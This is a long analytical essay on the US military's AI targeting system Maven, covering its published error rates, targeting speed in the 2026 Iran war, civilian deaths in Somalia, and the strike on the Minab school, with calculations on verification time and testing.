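Maven's 2017 models labeled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan the next year the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. Nearly all the published accuracy figures come from Manson's book. One appears in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that The Intercept published with Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the investigation.

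| Place and period | Conditions | Published figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, from December 2017 | Drone video | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| First generation of models, place not given | New terrain, uncertain conditions | Below 30% accurate, at times below 10% | Bot Mutiny |
| Afghanistan, year not given | Dusty yellow ground | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
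| Philippines, year not given | People in front of green jungle | 30% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Ukraine, "long after" Maven's arrival there | Not given | Ten false detections per square kilometer | *Point, click, destroy* |

The algorithms also had trouble with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. During the 18th Airborne Corps's exercises, soldiers noticed an algorithm doing worse as the weather changed, and developers quickly improved it. This shows the value of keeping engineers close to users, which the Patriot program had failed to do, but the soldiers had been using the weaker version until someone noticed the problem.

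The drop from 70 to 30 percent shows why an error rate measured in one place says little about another. The figures are also hard to combine, because a "success rate" could mean the hit rate or the share of detections that are correct. The Ukrainian figure is the most useful one for a reviewer. If there are *d* real targets per square kilometer and the software finds a share *h* of them, then

$$\text{share of detections that are false}=\frac{10}{10+hd}$$

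With *h* at 70 percent, 74 percent of detections are false on a dense battlefield with five real targets per square kilometer, and 97 percent are false when there is one real target per two square kilometers. In both cases, a person has to reject most of what the software detects. An officer who does that all day has good reason to stay skeptical, though less so as the software improves. But one officer described the work to Manson as "Accept. Accept. Accept."

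Some of these figures are several years old, and the current models are surely better. But when Stanley and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, publicly praised the speed of AI in the Iran war, neither gave an error rate.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known measure of Maven's speed comes from the 18th Airborne Corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises, which end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco, who interviewed participants between June 2023 and February 2024, reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. The comparison concerns efficiency, which the corps's commander also used to judge the developers' progress. No civilians live near the practice targets, so the exercises are a poor test of how often such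 a small cell would attack the wrong thing.

A senior targeting officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Army leaders hoped for 1,000 decisions an hour, counting decisions to reject a target. If 20 people split these equally and each decided alone, each person would have 72 seconds per target. If two people had to look at each target, each would have 36 seconds.

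Faster targeting need not mean less analysis of each target. Cukor said in March 2026 that before these tools his colleagues spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. Taken literally, that means 100 minutes of work on a target included three minutes of analysis. If software did all the collecting, the same person could spend those 100 minutes analyzing 33 targets for three minutes each, or ten targets for ten minutes each. The second option is still ten times as fast as the old process and gives each target more than three times as much analysis.

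CSIS writes that the Smart System can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Cukor's figures show how that could be true, but whether it is depends on how commanders use the time saved. The officer with 80 targets an hour used it for more targets. Manson told GZERO Media that the process now moves so fast that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding.

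### Thirty-eight days in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began at 1:15 a.m., and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, as New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury* reported. Later totals come from successive editions of the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from Central Command (CENTCOM). The daily rates below are approximate because they are differences between rounded totals.

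| Period | Running total | Targets per day in the period | Source of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 1,000 | New Kerala |
| Days 2 to 13 (to 12 March) | about 6,000 | 420 | CENTCOM |
| Days 14 to 29 (to 28 March) | more than 11,000 | 310 | CENTCOM |
| Days 30 to 38 (to 6 April) | more than 13,000 | 220 | CENTCOM |

The average over the 38 days was about 340 targets a day, below the 429 a day that Israel reported for its first five weeks in Gaza. Stanley said that Maven had helped strike all 13,000 targets. He also said, in a sworn declaration that Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, that the military had used AI to send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Neither statement specifies how much the software contributed to a typical strike, and "helped" could mean anything from proposing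 the target to displaying it on a map.

CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Smart System. That implies an old limit of about 100 targets a day, which is hard to believe as a limit on American bombing, because Israel averaged 155 a day in Gaza in 2008. The figure makes more sense as a measure of how many new targets a staff could prepare. The first day is a poor test of that, too, since planners choose a war's opening targets before it starts. The campaign also never came close to 5,000 targets a day.

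Caine said on 8 April, according to LatestLY, that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were "dynamic", meaning that they emerged in real time. That is about 105 a day, and for some of them, such as a missile launcher about to move, minutes mattered. The other 9,000 or so were presumably planned in advance, and for those the American side set the pace. Spending one analyst-hour on each of 340 targets a day would have taken 43 people working eight-hour shifts. Even ten hours each would have taken about 430, far fewer than the 2,000 who staffed the cell in 2003. So the number of targets did not by itself force anyone to review them quickly. At 5,000 targets a day, ten hours each would take more than 6,000 analysts, and the number of targets could start to limit review time.

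Officials have consistently said that humans decide what to strike. In March Cooper said that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and that AI could cut processes that had taken hours or days to seconds, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). At a Pentagon briefing after the fighting paused, he said, "Humans are always in the loop in this process" (New Kerala, 2026). Both statements can be true whether an officer approves each target in seconds or studies it for a day. Cooper did not say how long reviewers spent on each target or what share they rejected, which would help distinguish the two cases.

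Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review a proposed target and that mistakes would follow. He did not say how he knew how long reviewers had. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes him and links the software to the strike that hit a girls' school at Minab on the first day of the war. Feldstein's other criticism, that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory, is easier to support, because Iran was still attacking American forces in the region nearly nine months after the war began.

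By July, according to Axios's sources, Cooper had told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted. Israeli officers described the same problem in Gaza, where the army responded by lowering its threshold for selecting targets. There is no public report that the Americans did the same, but any software that lists targets carries a similar risk, because once a military has struck the clearest targets, a smaller share of the remaining candidates are real ones.

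### Somalia before and after Maven

If AI made American targeting more precise, civilian harm per strike should have fallen where the military introduced it. Shabibi could look for such a drop in Somalia because Airwars has recorded alleged US strikes there since 2007. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept's article, gives Airwars's counts for the two years on either side of Maven's arrival in December 2017.

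| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Minimum deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. The rise splits into two factors:

$$\frac{79}{25}\approx 3.2 \approx \underbrace{2.4}_{\text{more strikes}}\times\underbrace{1.3}_{\text{more deaths per strike}}$$

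At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the larger number of strikes, and 19 reflect deadlier strikes. The increase in deadliness is also uncertain. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. Even if the risk per strike had not changed, a gap of that size would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time.

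The greater obstacle to blaming Maven is that the rules changed in the same year. In March 2017, as The Intercept (2019) reported, President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", lifting Obama-era restrictions that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and it used private contractors more. Looser rules would be expected to produce more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike, and a critic would expect the same of hurried AI targeting. Because both changes came within nine months, the totals are not enough to separate their effects.

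Maven's early history is also evidence against a large effect. The special operators in Somalia disconnected it at first, so it could not have influenced strikes during that time. Nobody outside the military knows how many of the 153 strikes it influenced later, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi concedes that this makes it almost impossible to establish AI's role in civilian harm from a large sample. Counting the strikes between March and December 2017 separately would be a partial test. If the rise had already begun by December, the rules would be the likelier cause.

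The data do not support the case for Maven either. Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced harm in Somalia or made targeting more accurate, and this is true whatever caused the increase.

The American military disputes the counts of civilian casualties. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command admitted to only two in more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed near the town of El Buur on 1 April 2018. Airwars thought the real number of deaths might be up to 6,800 percent higher, or about 138. Pulitzer Center (2023) describes a Pentagon inquiry into the strike that acknowledged the two deaths but found that those responsible had followed standard procedures. If the official count were right, there would be almost no civilian harm for AI to have reduced or increased.

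### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 meters away, two friends were driving a 35-year-old farm worker named Barakat home from an olive press. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), the version of the investigation that Airwars published, draws on Manson's book for the American side of what happened next. Most surveillance was trained on the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

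Helicopters fired on Barakat's vehicle. He lost his right arm, and his friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. The Pentagon opened a second review after the American broadcaster NPR investigated, but never released the results.

As far as the public record shows, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the error was a person's decision, in the middle of a raid, that the vehicle was a threat. The case still counts against the idea that more detection always protects civilians, because the three men would probably have driven home if Maven had missed the vehicle as the human observers did.

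### When faster targeting could spare civilians

Supporters of Maven argue that better information prevents mistakes. An extract from Manson's book in Breaking Defense (2026) reports their claim that the precision of algorithms will limit both civilian and friendly-fire casualties. Palantir told The Intercept and Airwars that its technology was critical to protecting civilians.

The strongest evidence of Maven's speed is a test on real footage. American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed that a shepherd had walked into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot him. When the team ran the same video through Maven, the software found him in less than a second. That difference could save a bystander's life in the last moments before a launch. But the team chose this one video knowing that it showed a person, so the test does not show how often Maven would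 miss someone or detect a person who wasn't there.

Other examples are counterfactuals that nobody can test. An American drone strike in Kabul in 2021, which did not use Maven, killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team wrote that they would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the technology. Another member, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that "An algorithm would never have taken that shot" and that a machine can't be worse than a human. The Patriot computer that labeled a Tornado as an incoming missile is a counterexample, though it used much older technology.

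Speed has protected some people, namely American aircrews. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the Air Force reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command said AI had cut the time needed to get intelligence about threats into the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Brennan supports such tools but argues that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation. Her example involves warnings, not targets, and a false warning leads to an unnecessary turn by the pilot rather than a mistaken strike.

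The same difference applies to civilians. If detection software mistakes a rock for a person, the error delays a strike when the crew is looking for bystanders but may start one when the crew is looking for fighters. A military could therefore set a low threshold for warnings about bystanders, accepting many false alarms, and require much stronger evidence before the software nominates a target. Maven's ability to find a man in under a second is useful for both tasks, but almost all the published measures of its success concern finding targets.

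More precise strikes may not reduce total civilian deaths if commanders order more of them. After the number of strikes in Somalia rose 2.4-fold, civilian deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 percent to keep total deaths constant. Faster targeting makes it easier to order more strikes, as Kraus also points out.

Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. He said the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterward, because then no one can tell whether the tools are making things better or worse. He also said militaries could have features designed to prevent civilian harm but rarely ask for them.

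## The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and the ground beside it in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, called it the deadliest reported strike of the war. The US military had recorded the site as a military facility years earlier and never corrected the record. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of what is known about how that record led to a strike comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN.

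### Who fired, and how many people died

Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) points out that only the United States fired Tomahawks in this war. The American military's own assessment also indicated that the United States was responsible. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (CNN, July 2026) reports that analysts finished the first two stages of this "battle damage assessment" within a week. Those stages cover basic questions, such as whether a strike hit its intended target. On 11 March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two US officials describing the same preliminary finding. In May, Admiral Cooper conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

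The government has still not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump told Fox News in July that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was "possible", but also suggested, without offering evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the school could be "AI generated".

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. In the first week, a panel of UN experts cited reports that more than 160 children had been killed (TimesLIVE, 2026). Iranian officials put the toll at more than 175 children and teachers, Reuters reported in May (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). Other counts come from Iranian state media, cited by Cohen, and from Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, and the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, both cited by Shalev. A separate UN letter in July mentioned at least 168 deaths but did not present this as a final count (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made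 Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

| Who gave the figure | Published | People killed | Of whom children |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel of experts, citing reports | 4 March | not given | more than 160 |
| Iranian officials | May | more than 175 | not given |
| Iranian state media | July | 182 | 168 |
| UN letter, citing information received | July | at least 168 | not given |
| Minab's prosecutor | September | 156 | 120 |
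| UN fact-finding mission | September | 157 | 123 |

Much of the variation in reported death tolls seems to come from different uses of the number 168. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) uses it for everyone killed, as the UN letter did. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman also spoke of 168 "little angels", according to Middle East Eye. Someone may have mistaken an early total for the number of children.

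The lower counts are more credible. The prosecutor listed 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, which adds up to 155, one short of the published total. If 26 teachers died, the state media's figure of 14 adults is too low. The UN mission's count implies 34 adults, within two of the prosecutor's. Airwars spent months recording the names and ages of the dead and also documented more than 100 schoolchildren among them, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

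The spokesman called the attack a "double-tap", a term for a second strike timed to hit survivors and rescuers. The UN mission and Bloomberg both reported two missiles, but the number alone does not establish that intention, because planners may assign two missiles to one target to be sure of destroying it.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building stands less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which Livingstone cites, the building was inside the installation's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The American record may therefore once have been right, or at least a reasonable reading of the images.

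Later images contradicted it. By 2018 commercial satellite pictures showed brightly colored walls and a football pitch, according to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), Chinese state broadcaster CCTV's summary of the American reporting. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Planners used the main database to choose targets, and nobody entered the correction there.

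The school was also easy to find without satellite images. Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti's (2026) Semafor article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Albergotti interviewed former military officials about how the United States normally prepares such strikes. They said the compound was probably a "deliberate" target, meaning one that planners select in advance, on a list the military had built over decades. Central Command maintains the list and military lawyers examine it. They would have removed the site had they known it was a school.

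Reviewers would normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looked odd, they could request a check by image-recognition software, which compares satellite pictures pixel by pixel to find changes. The software might well have found the new wall and the separate entrance. But reviewers had to suspect a change before requesting the comparison, and without an older picture beside the current one they had little reason to suspect one. Military experts told Albergotti it was unclear whether anyone had requested the comparison for Minab.

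Cohen reports that critical databases carried a more direct warning, with notices that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. CNN's sources said senior commanders bypassed the notices and approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the mistake.

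The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, and the wall had stood for about ten years by then. Time ran short only because the military left the checking until the war was about to begin. Spending an hour on each of the roughly 1,000 targets struck on the first day, enough to open a recent image and search for the address, would have taken one analyst 125 working days. The full target list is presumably many times longer, but ten analysts could have checked even 20,000 sites in about a year.

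Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones but had no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that "The main problem was not the AI" but how close the school was to a military object. The school's closeness to the base would be the main explanation if missiles aimed at the base had strayed or their blast had spread. But according to Bloomberg's sources, the military had recorded the school's own site as a Guard Corps facility. If they are right, accurate missiles would have hit the school however far away the base was.

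### What Pentagon investigators told Bloomberg

Bloomberg published its investigation on 19 September 2026, relying on Pentagon officials with direct knowledge of the internal inquiry. The fullest summary is Kalinin (2026), *Удар США по школе в Иране*, a Russian-language article in the Ukrainian magazine Focus. The officials blamed a combination of faulty intelligence, outdated satellite images and excessive reliance on the Maven Smart System. One of them said the military had been confident in its intelligence and Minab showed that it should never be too confident.

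Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory information in the intelligence on potential targets. It gave no such warning about Minab. The Pentagon had cut the command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the site before the strike.

Palantir replied, according to CCTV, that it was "not responsible for the underlying data" or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. According to Kalinin, the company also said there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

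Palantir has a strong case on the data. American intelligence staff created the record, left it unrevised and put the correction in the wrong place. A contractor could not be expected to know what a building in Minab was used for. The second part of the reply is weaker, because it addresses who was responsible for finding flaws rather than what users had been led to expect. The staff's expectation was not absurd. Maven's map marks schools, hospitals and other no-strike sites in blue, so someone looking at a site without a blue outline could easily suppose that the system had compared all its sources and found no school.

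But displaying many sources together is different from comparing them. No public account says whether Maven's sources included the system that held the 2019 note, or whether Maven displayed the warnings that CNN's sources described. The software's design would be partly to blame if the warnings were in the databases but did not appear on Maven's screen. If they did appear and people ignored them, Palantir's defense would be much stronger.

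### Whether Maven chose the school

Early suspicion fell on chatbots because Maven included Claude. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* pointed to outdated data and found that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role. Albergotti went further in March, writing that the speculation about AI was wrong.

EconoTimes, summarizing Bloomberg's investigation, reports that military records still labeled the site as a Guard Corps facility and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Bloomberg's sources also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that the system had cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes.

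The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Albergotti's sources explained how a site like this gets onto the military's standing list, and Bloomberg's described how Maven proposed it for a particular day. Maven could have ranked a target that people had put on the list long before. In that case, "recommended" would mean that Maven's ranking helped determine which sites the military struck first, not that Maven found the target.

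David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said on 23 October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. He cited no findings from the inquiry. His view is very likely right, and it is consistent with Bloomberg's reporting, which did not say that the software had ordered or carried out the attack. It leaves the main question open, because a person can make the final decision with nothing to go on except what the machine displays.

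That seems to have happened here. If the target list, Maven's recommendation and the lawyers' review all depended on the same database entry, their agreement gave as little confirmation as the agreement between the two Patriot batteries in 2003.

There is a good argument that the strike would have happened without Maven. The record was wrong before Maven processed it, and the people maintaining it had not corrected the error in about ten years. Planners working by hand from the same database would have found the same label. They might have spent the extra hours copying coordinates and matching weapons to targets, and neither task would have revealed the school. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders were also willing to override written warnings, so a slower tool probably would not have made them careful.

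Maven could still have made the difference in two ways. Without it, a staff that needed hours for each list might have proposed fewer targets on the first day and left out a minor building beside a naval compound. Staff who knew that no software was checking the age of the records might also have checked it themselves. Bloomberg's sources raised the second possibility, which doesn't require Maven to have made any error. The stale record was a necessary cause of the strike, and Maven probably was not, though only the inquiry's evidence about the people who built the list could settle whether it was.

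Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since software can process far more images and public records than analysts can. A program that compared every listed site with recent images could well have caught it. The military had software that could do this but, by his sources' account, normally used it only after a reviewer raised a doubt. In the same article, Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, warned of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs and short-circuiting critical human review". His warning is compatible with Albergotti's argument, because the military could have used automation to look for reasons not to strike but used it mainly to prepare strikes faster.

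### The UN mission's findings

The UN fact-finding mission, led by Sara Hossain, dated its report 14 September 2026, a few days before Bloomberg's investigation appeared. It found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had attacked the school and that the attack was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

According to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the mission found that the United States had relied on insufficiently verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The mission said that failing to update the intelligence and confirm that the building was still a military objective went beyond simple negligence. It said the United States directed the strikes at the school building while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

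News reports differ on which crime the mission named. EconoTimes quotes it as "making a civilian object the object of an attack". Reuters describes an indiscriminate attack, and both Shalev and Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quote a sentence from the report about "launching an indiscriminate attack" that harmed civilians. The second version better fits the mission's emphasis on recklessness. Anzalone's summary, that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building", is easy to misread. The mission concluded that American forces aimed at this building and took an unjustifiable risk about what it was, which is different from knowing that it was full of children. It rejected the idea that missiles meant for the neighboring base had hit the school by accident.

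The mission also found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. Cooper had told Congress in May that the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base" and that this made the inquiry "complex", according to Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). The wall and separate entrance count against describing the school as part of the neighboring base, which may well have been active. Under the laws of war, being next to a base does not make a school a target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

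The supposed presence of a commander complicates the explanation that the target record was out of date. If planners chose the building because of a recent report about a person, someone had considered the site shortly before the strike, and the mistake was partly a failure to check that report. Both explanations could be true, because a report of a commander would have seemed more plausible at a place the database listed as a Guard Corps facility. Still, the mission had written to Washington three times without getting a reply, so it must have learned about American intelligence from other sources. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the evidence on how the target file worked, while the mission's finding on the building's use agrees with the satellite images.

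### The inquiry that stayed unpublished

The Pentagon gave its inquiry to a general officer from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. The officer submitted a first version to the command in April, according to members of Congress. Cooper said on 19 May that the inquiry was nearing its end. In a letter dated 13 July, Democratic senators asked for the complete findings and an unclassified version by 20 July (Sen. Schiff's office, 2026). A defense official told CNN that week that the investigation was "ongoing".

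CNN's sources also said that commanders had not ordered the third stage of the battle damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the satellite images and other intelligence on a strike. They called the omission unprecedented for a strike of such importance. One source said that senior leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of the previous year, when an assessment by the agency had undermined Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program. The agency's director later lost his job. Another official told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay after April came from tracing failures that went back years. That is plausible for an error that began with a record from before 2016, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon could not publish even interim findings.

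The Pentagon's report on the strike had been nearly finished for months, according to a 15 October Bloomberg account summarized in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff that it would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Representative Jason Crow had asked Hegseth for a publication date by 26 October. By early December there was still no sign that the Pentagon had released the report.

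The secrecy did military as well as political harm. Central Command "locked down" the interviews with the service members involved, so only a handful of officers could read them, even though it was still launching strikes and its other planners could have used the lessons. Planners who still expected Maven to flag old records could not learn from Minab that Maven would not do this.

The official figures also do not show how common such errors were. Cooper told senators in May that there was "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions" (quoted in The Intercept, 2026). This counts investigations and omits errors that nobody investigates, so the resulting ratio of less than 0.01 percent is not an error rate. The UN mission examined a second American strike, on a sports center in Lamerd, and also judged it a war crime. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible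 US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports at least 178 deaths from the two strikes, which implies at least 21 in Lamerd, based on the mission's count for Minab.

### Relying on a check that did not exist

Bloomberg's sources made two different allegations about trust in Maven. The first is that staff put too much confidence in its recommendations, a mistake similar to that of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado after believing a missile symbol. The second is that staff took the lack of a warning to mean that the records were current. Palantir's reply and the military's use of image comparison suggest that Maven was not built to check whether they were.

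The second allegation is that the staff relied on an alert Maven was not built to give. Psychologists who study automation bias call it an omission error when people miss a problem because a machine did not alert them to it. Usually the machine has an alarm that fails, as when *Gettysburg*'s IFF, which was supposed to mark friendly aircraft, sometimes didn't. Here the staff would have been wrong even if Maven had done everything its makers intended. Testing how accurately Maven identifies trucks or ranks weapons would not have revealed their mistake.

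The effect of such a belief is easy to calculate. Suppose that in any year a share *r* of the listed sites changes from military to civilian use without anyone updating the record. After *t* years without a check, and after a screening that catches a share *v* of the outdated records, a list of *N* sites still contains

$$N\left[1-(1-r)^t\right](1-v)$$

sites that are no longer military. If *r* is 1 percent, a list of 1,000 sites that nobody has checked for ten years has about 96 wrong entries. Staff who believe that the software catches nine in ten of them will expect about ten to remain. If the software does not check at all, *v* is zero and all 96 remain. The rate is invented, and most real records are probably newer than this one was. But staff with that belief would underestimate the danger tenfold, however good or bad the list was to begin with.

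No experiment described earlier tested this situation directly. The closest was Cummings and Guerlain's, but the students in that experiment were given on paper the fact that the software left out. The planners of the Minab strike would have had to search for what was missing, and people have less reason to search if they think a machine already has.

CNN's account suggests a different failure, in which commanders saw warnings that the intelligence was old but went ahead for the sake of speed. They would have knowingly accepted a risk rather than misunderstood their tools. Israeli officers said their army did the same with Lavender, but nobody at Central Command is reported to have measured the risk. Both accounts could be true if staff assumed that Maven would catch old records while their superiors overrode the warnings. Commanders may also have discounted the warnings because they, too,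 believed that Maven had checked the data, but no source has said so. The service members interviewed by the Pentagon's investigator presumably know which of these happened.

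## Testing and rules for weapon automation in wartime

No test of Maven's accuracy would have exposed its users' mistake about Minab, but tests can find other kinds of error. Showing that those errors are rare takes far more trials than most people expect.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a weapon makes a mistake with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a mistake is $(1-p)^n$. If that chance is below 5 percent for some value of *p*, a clean run lets testers reject the value with 95 percent confidence. The highest value they can't reject satisfies

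$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials with no mistakes, testers can say only that the error rate is probably below 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, they need about 300,000 trials with no mistakes, or about 474,000 if one mistake occurs.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Where such a rate has come up |
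|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | Wrong names on Lavender's list, according to Israeli officers |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | None; an illustration |
| 1 in 20,500 | 61,500 | Friendly aircraft lost to Patriots per sortie in 2003 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | None; an illustration |
| 1 in 450,000 | 1.35 million | The rate that would have made only 1 percent of the Patriots' engagements in 2003 mistaken |

At the pace of the 2003 air campaign, coalition aircraft would have needed about two years and eight months to fly 1.35 million sorties. The Patriot's 2017 flight tests were a far smaller sample, and its five hits in five tests rule out only miss rates above 45 percent.

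Measuring the error rate of a target list is much easier than proving that missile batteries almost never mistake a friend for an enemy. If ten analysts divided up 300 targets that a program had proposed and spent ten hours on each, they would finish in under eight weeks, and finding no errors would put the error rate below 1 in 100. An army could learn whether one name in ten on its list is wrong, or one in 100, and it could repeat the check whenever it changed the threshold.

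### What a test range leaves out

Live-fire tests provide very few trials, because each one uses up an interceptor and a target. False alarms are easier to count, since that only requires aircraft to fly past an active radar. An Army battery beside an air base with 300 flights a day could track 300,000 flights in under three years and record how often its computer labeled an aircraft a missile.

Those flights would not be 300,000 independent trials, though, because the same types of aircraft would fly the same approaches with working transponders, and there might be no other battery's radar near enough to interfere. A thousand such flights would not test a case like the Tornado's, which combined a particular path of descent with a silent transponder. In Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the journalist Kelsey Atherton cites the researcher Arthur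 Holland Michel's view that battlefield data will always vary more than the sample engineers use to build and check a system. Atherton also notes that the Army sent its Patriots to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks. Tests that realistically simulated the expected war would have had the wrong mix of missiles and friendly aircraft.

Software updates also complicate testing. Strictly speaking, testers have to start counting again after each change unless they can show that it doesn't affect classification. A program that is updated every month may never build up a long record for any one version.

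An enemy makes matters worse by looking for the cases that the machine gets wrong. Let *f* be the error rate on the range, *g* the error rate when the enemy uses some trick, and *s* the share of encounters in which the enemy uses it. The error rate in war is

$$(1-s)f + sg$$

If *f* is 1 in 100,000 and the enemy finds a decoy that fools the software half the time, using it in one encounter in 100 raises the rate to 0.5 percent, about 500 times the rate measured on the range. Testers who never thought of the decoy could have run a million trials without discovering this weakness.

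Simulators can run millions of engagements, but they include only the failures that programmers know how to model. For years, the Patriot's simulators did not model identification friend or foe (IFF), although an IFF failure had already killed two airmen and the Pentagon's testing office kept asking the Army to add it.

### Minutes per target

When nobody has shown that a machine is reliable, human review has to catch its mistakes, and the time available for that is a matter of division:

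$$\text{time per target} = \frac{\text{reviewers}\times\text{hours each works}}{\text{targets}}$$

If 25 analysts each spend eight hours a day checking proposed targets, they have two hours for each of 100 targets. With 1,000 targets, as on the first day of the Iran war, they have 12 minutes for each. An analyst can look at a recent image in that time, but can't order a new one or wait for a colleague to call back. Giving each of the 1,000 targets two hours would take 250 analysts.

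In the same calculation, if analysts take the 30 minutes a proper check needs, the team finishes 400 targets a day and 600 join the queue, so 3,000 are waiting after five days. The commander can add reviewers, strike fewer targets or shorten the review, and only the shorter review has no drawback that anyone will notice the same day.

A team can also divide its time unevenly. Spending five minutes on each of 900 easy targets and 75 minutes on each of 100 hard ones also takes 200 hours. This is sensible if the reviewers know which targets are hard, but the school at Minab would probably have been classed as easy, because its record looked ordinary.

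### What Directive 3000.09 requires

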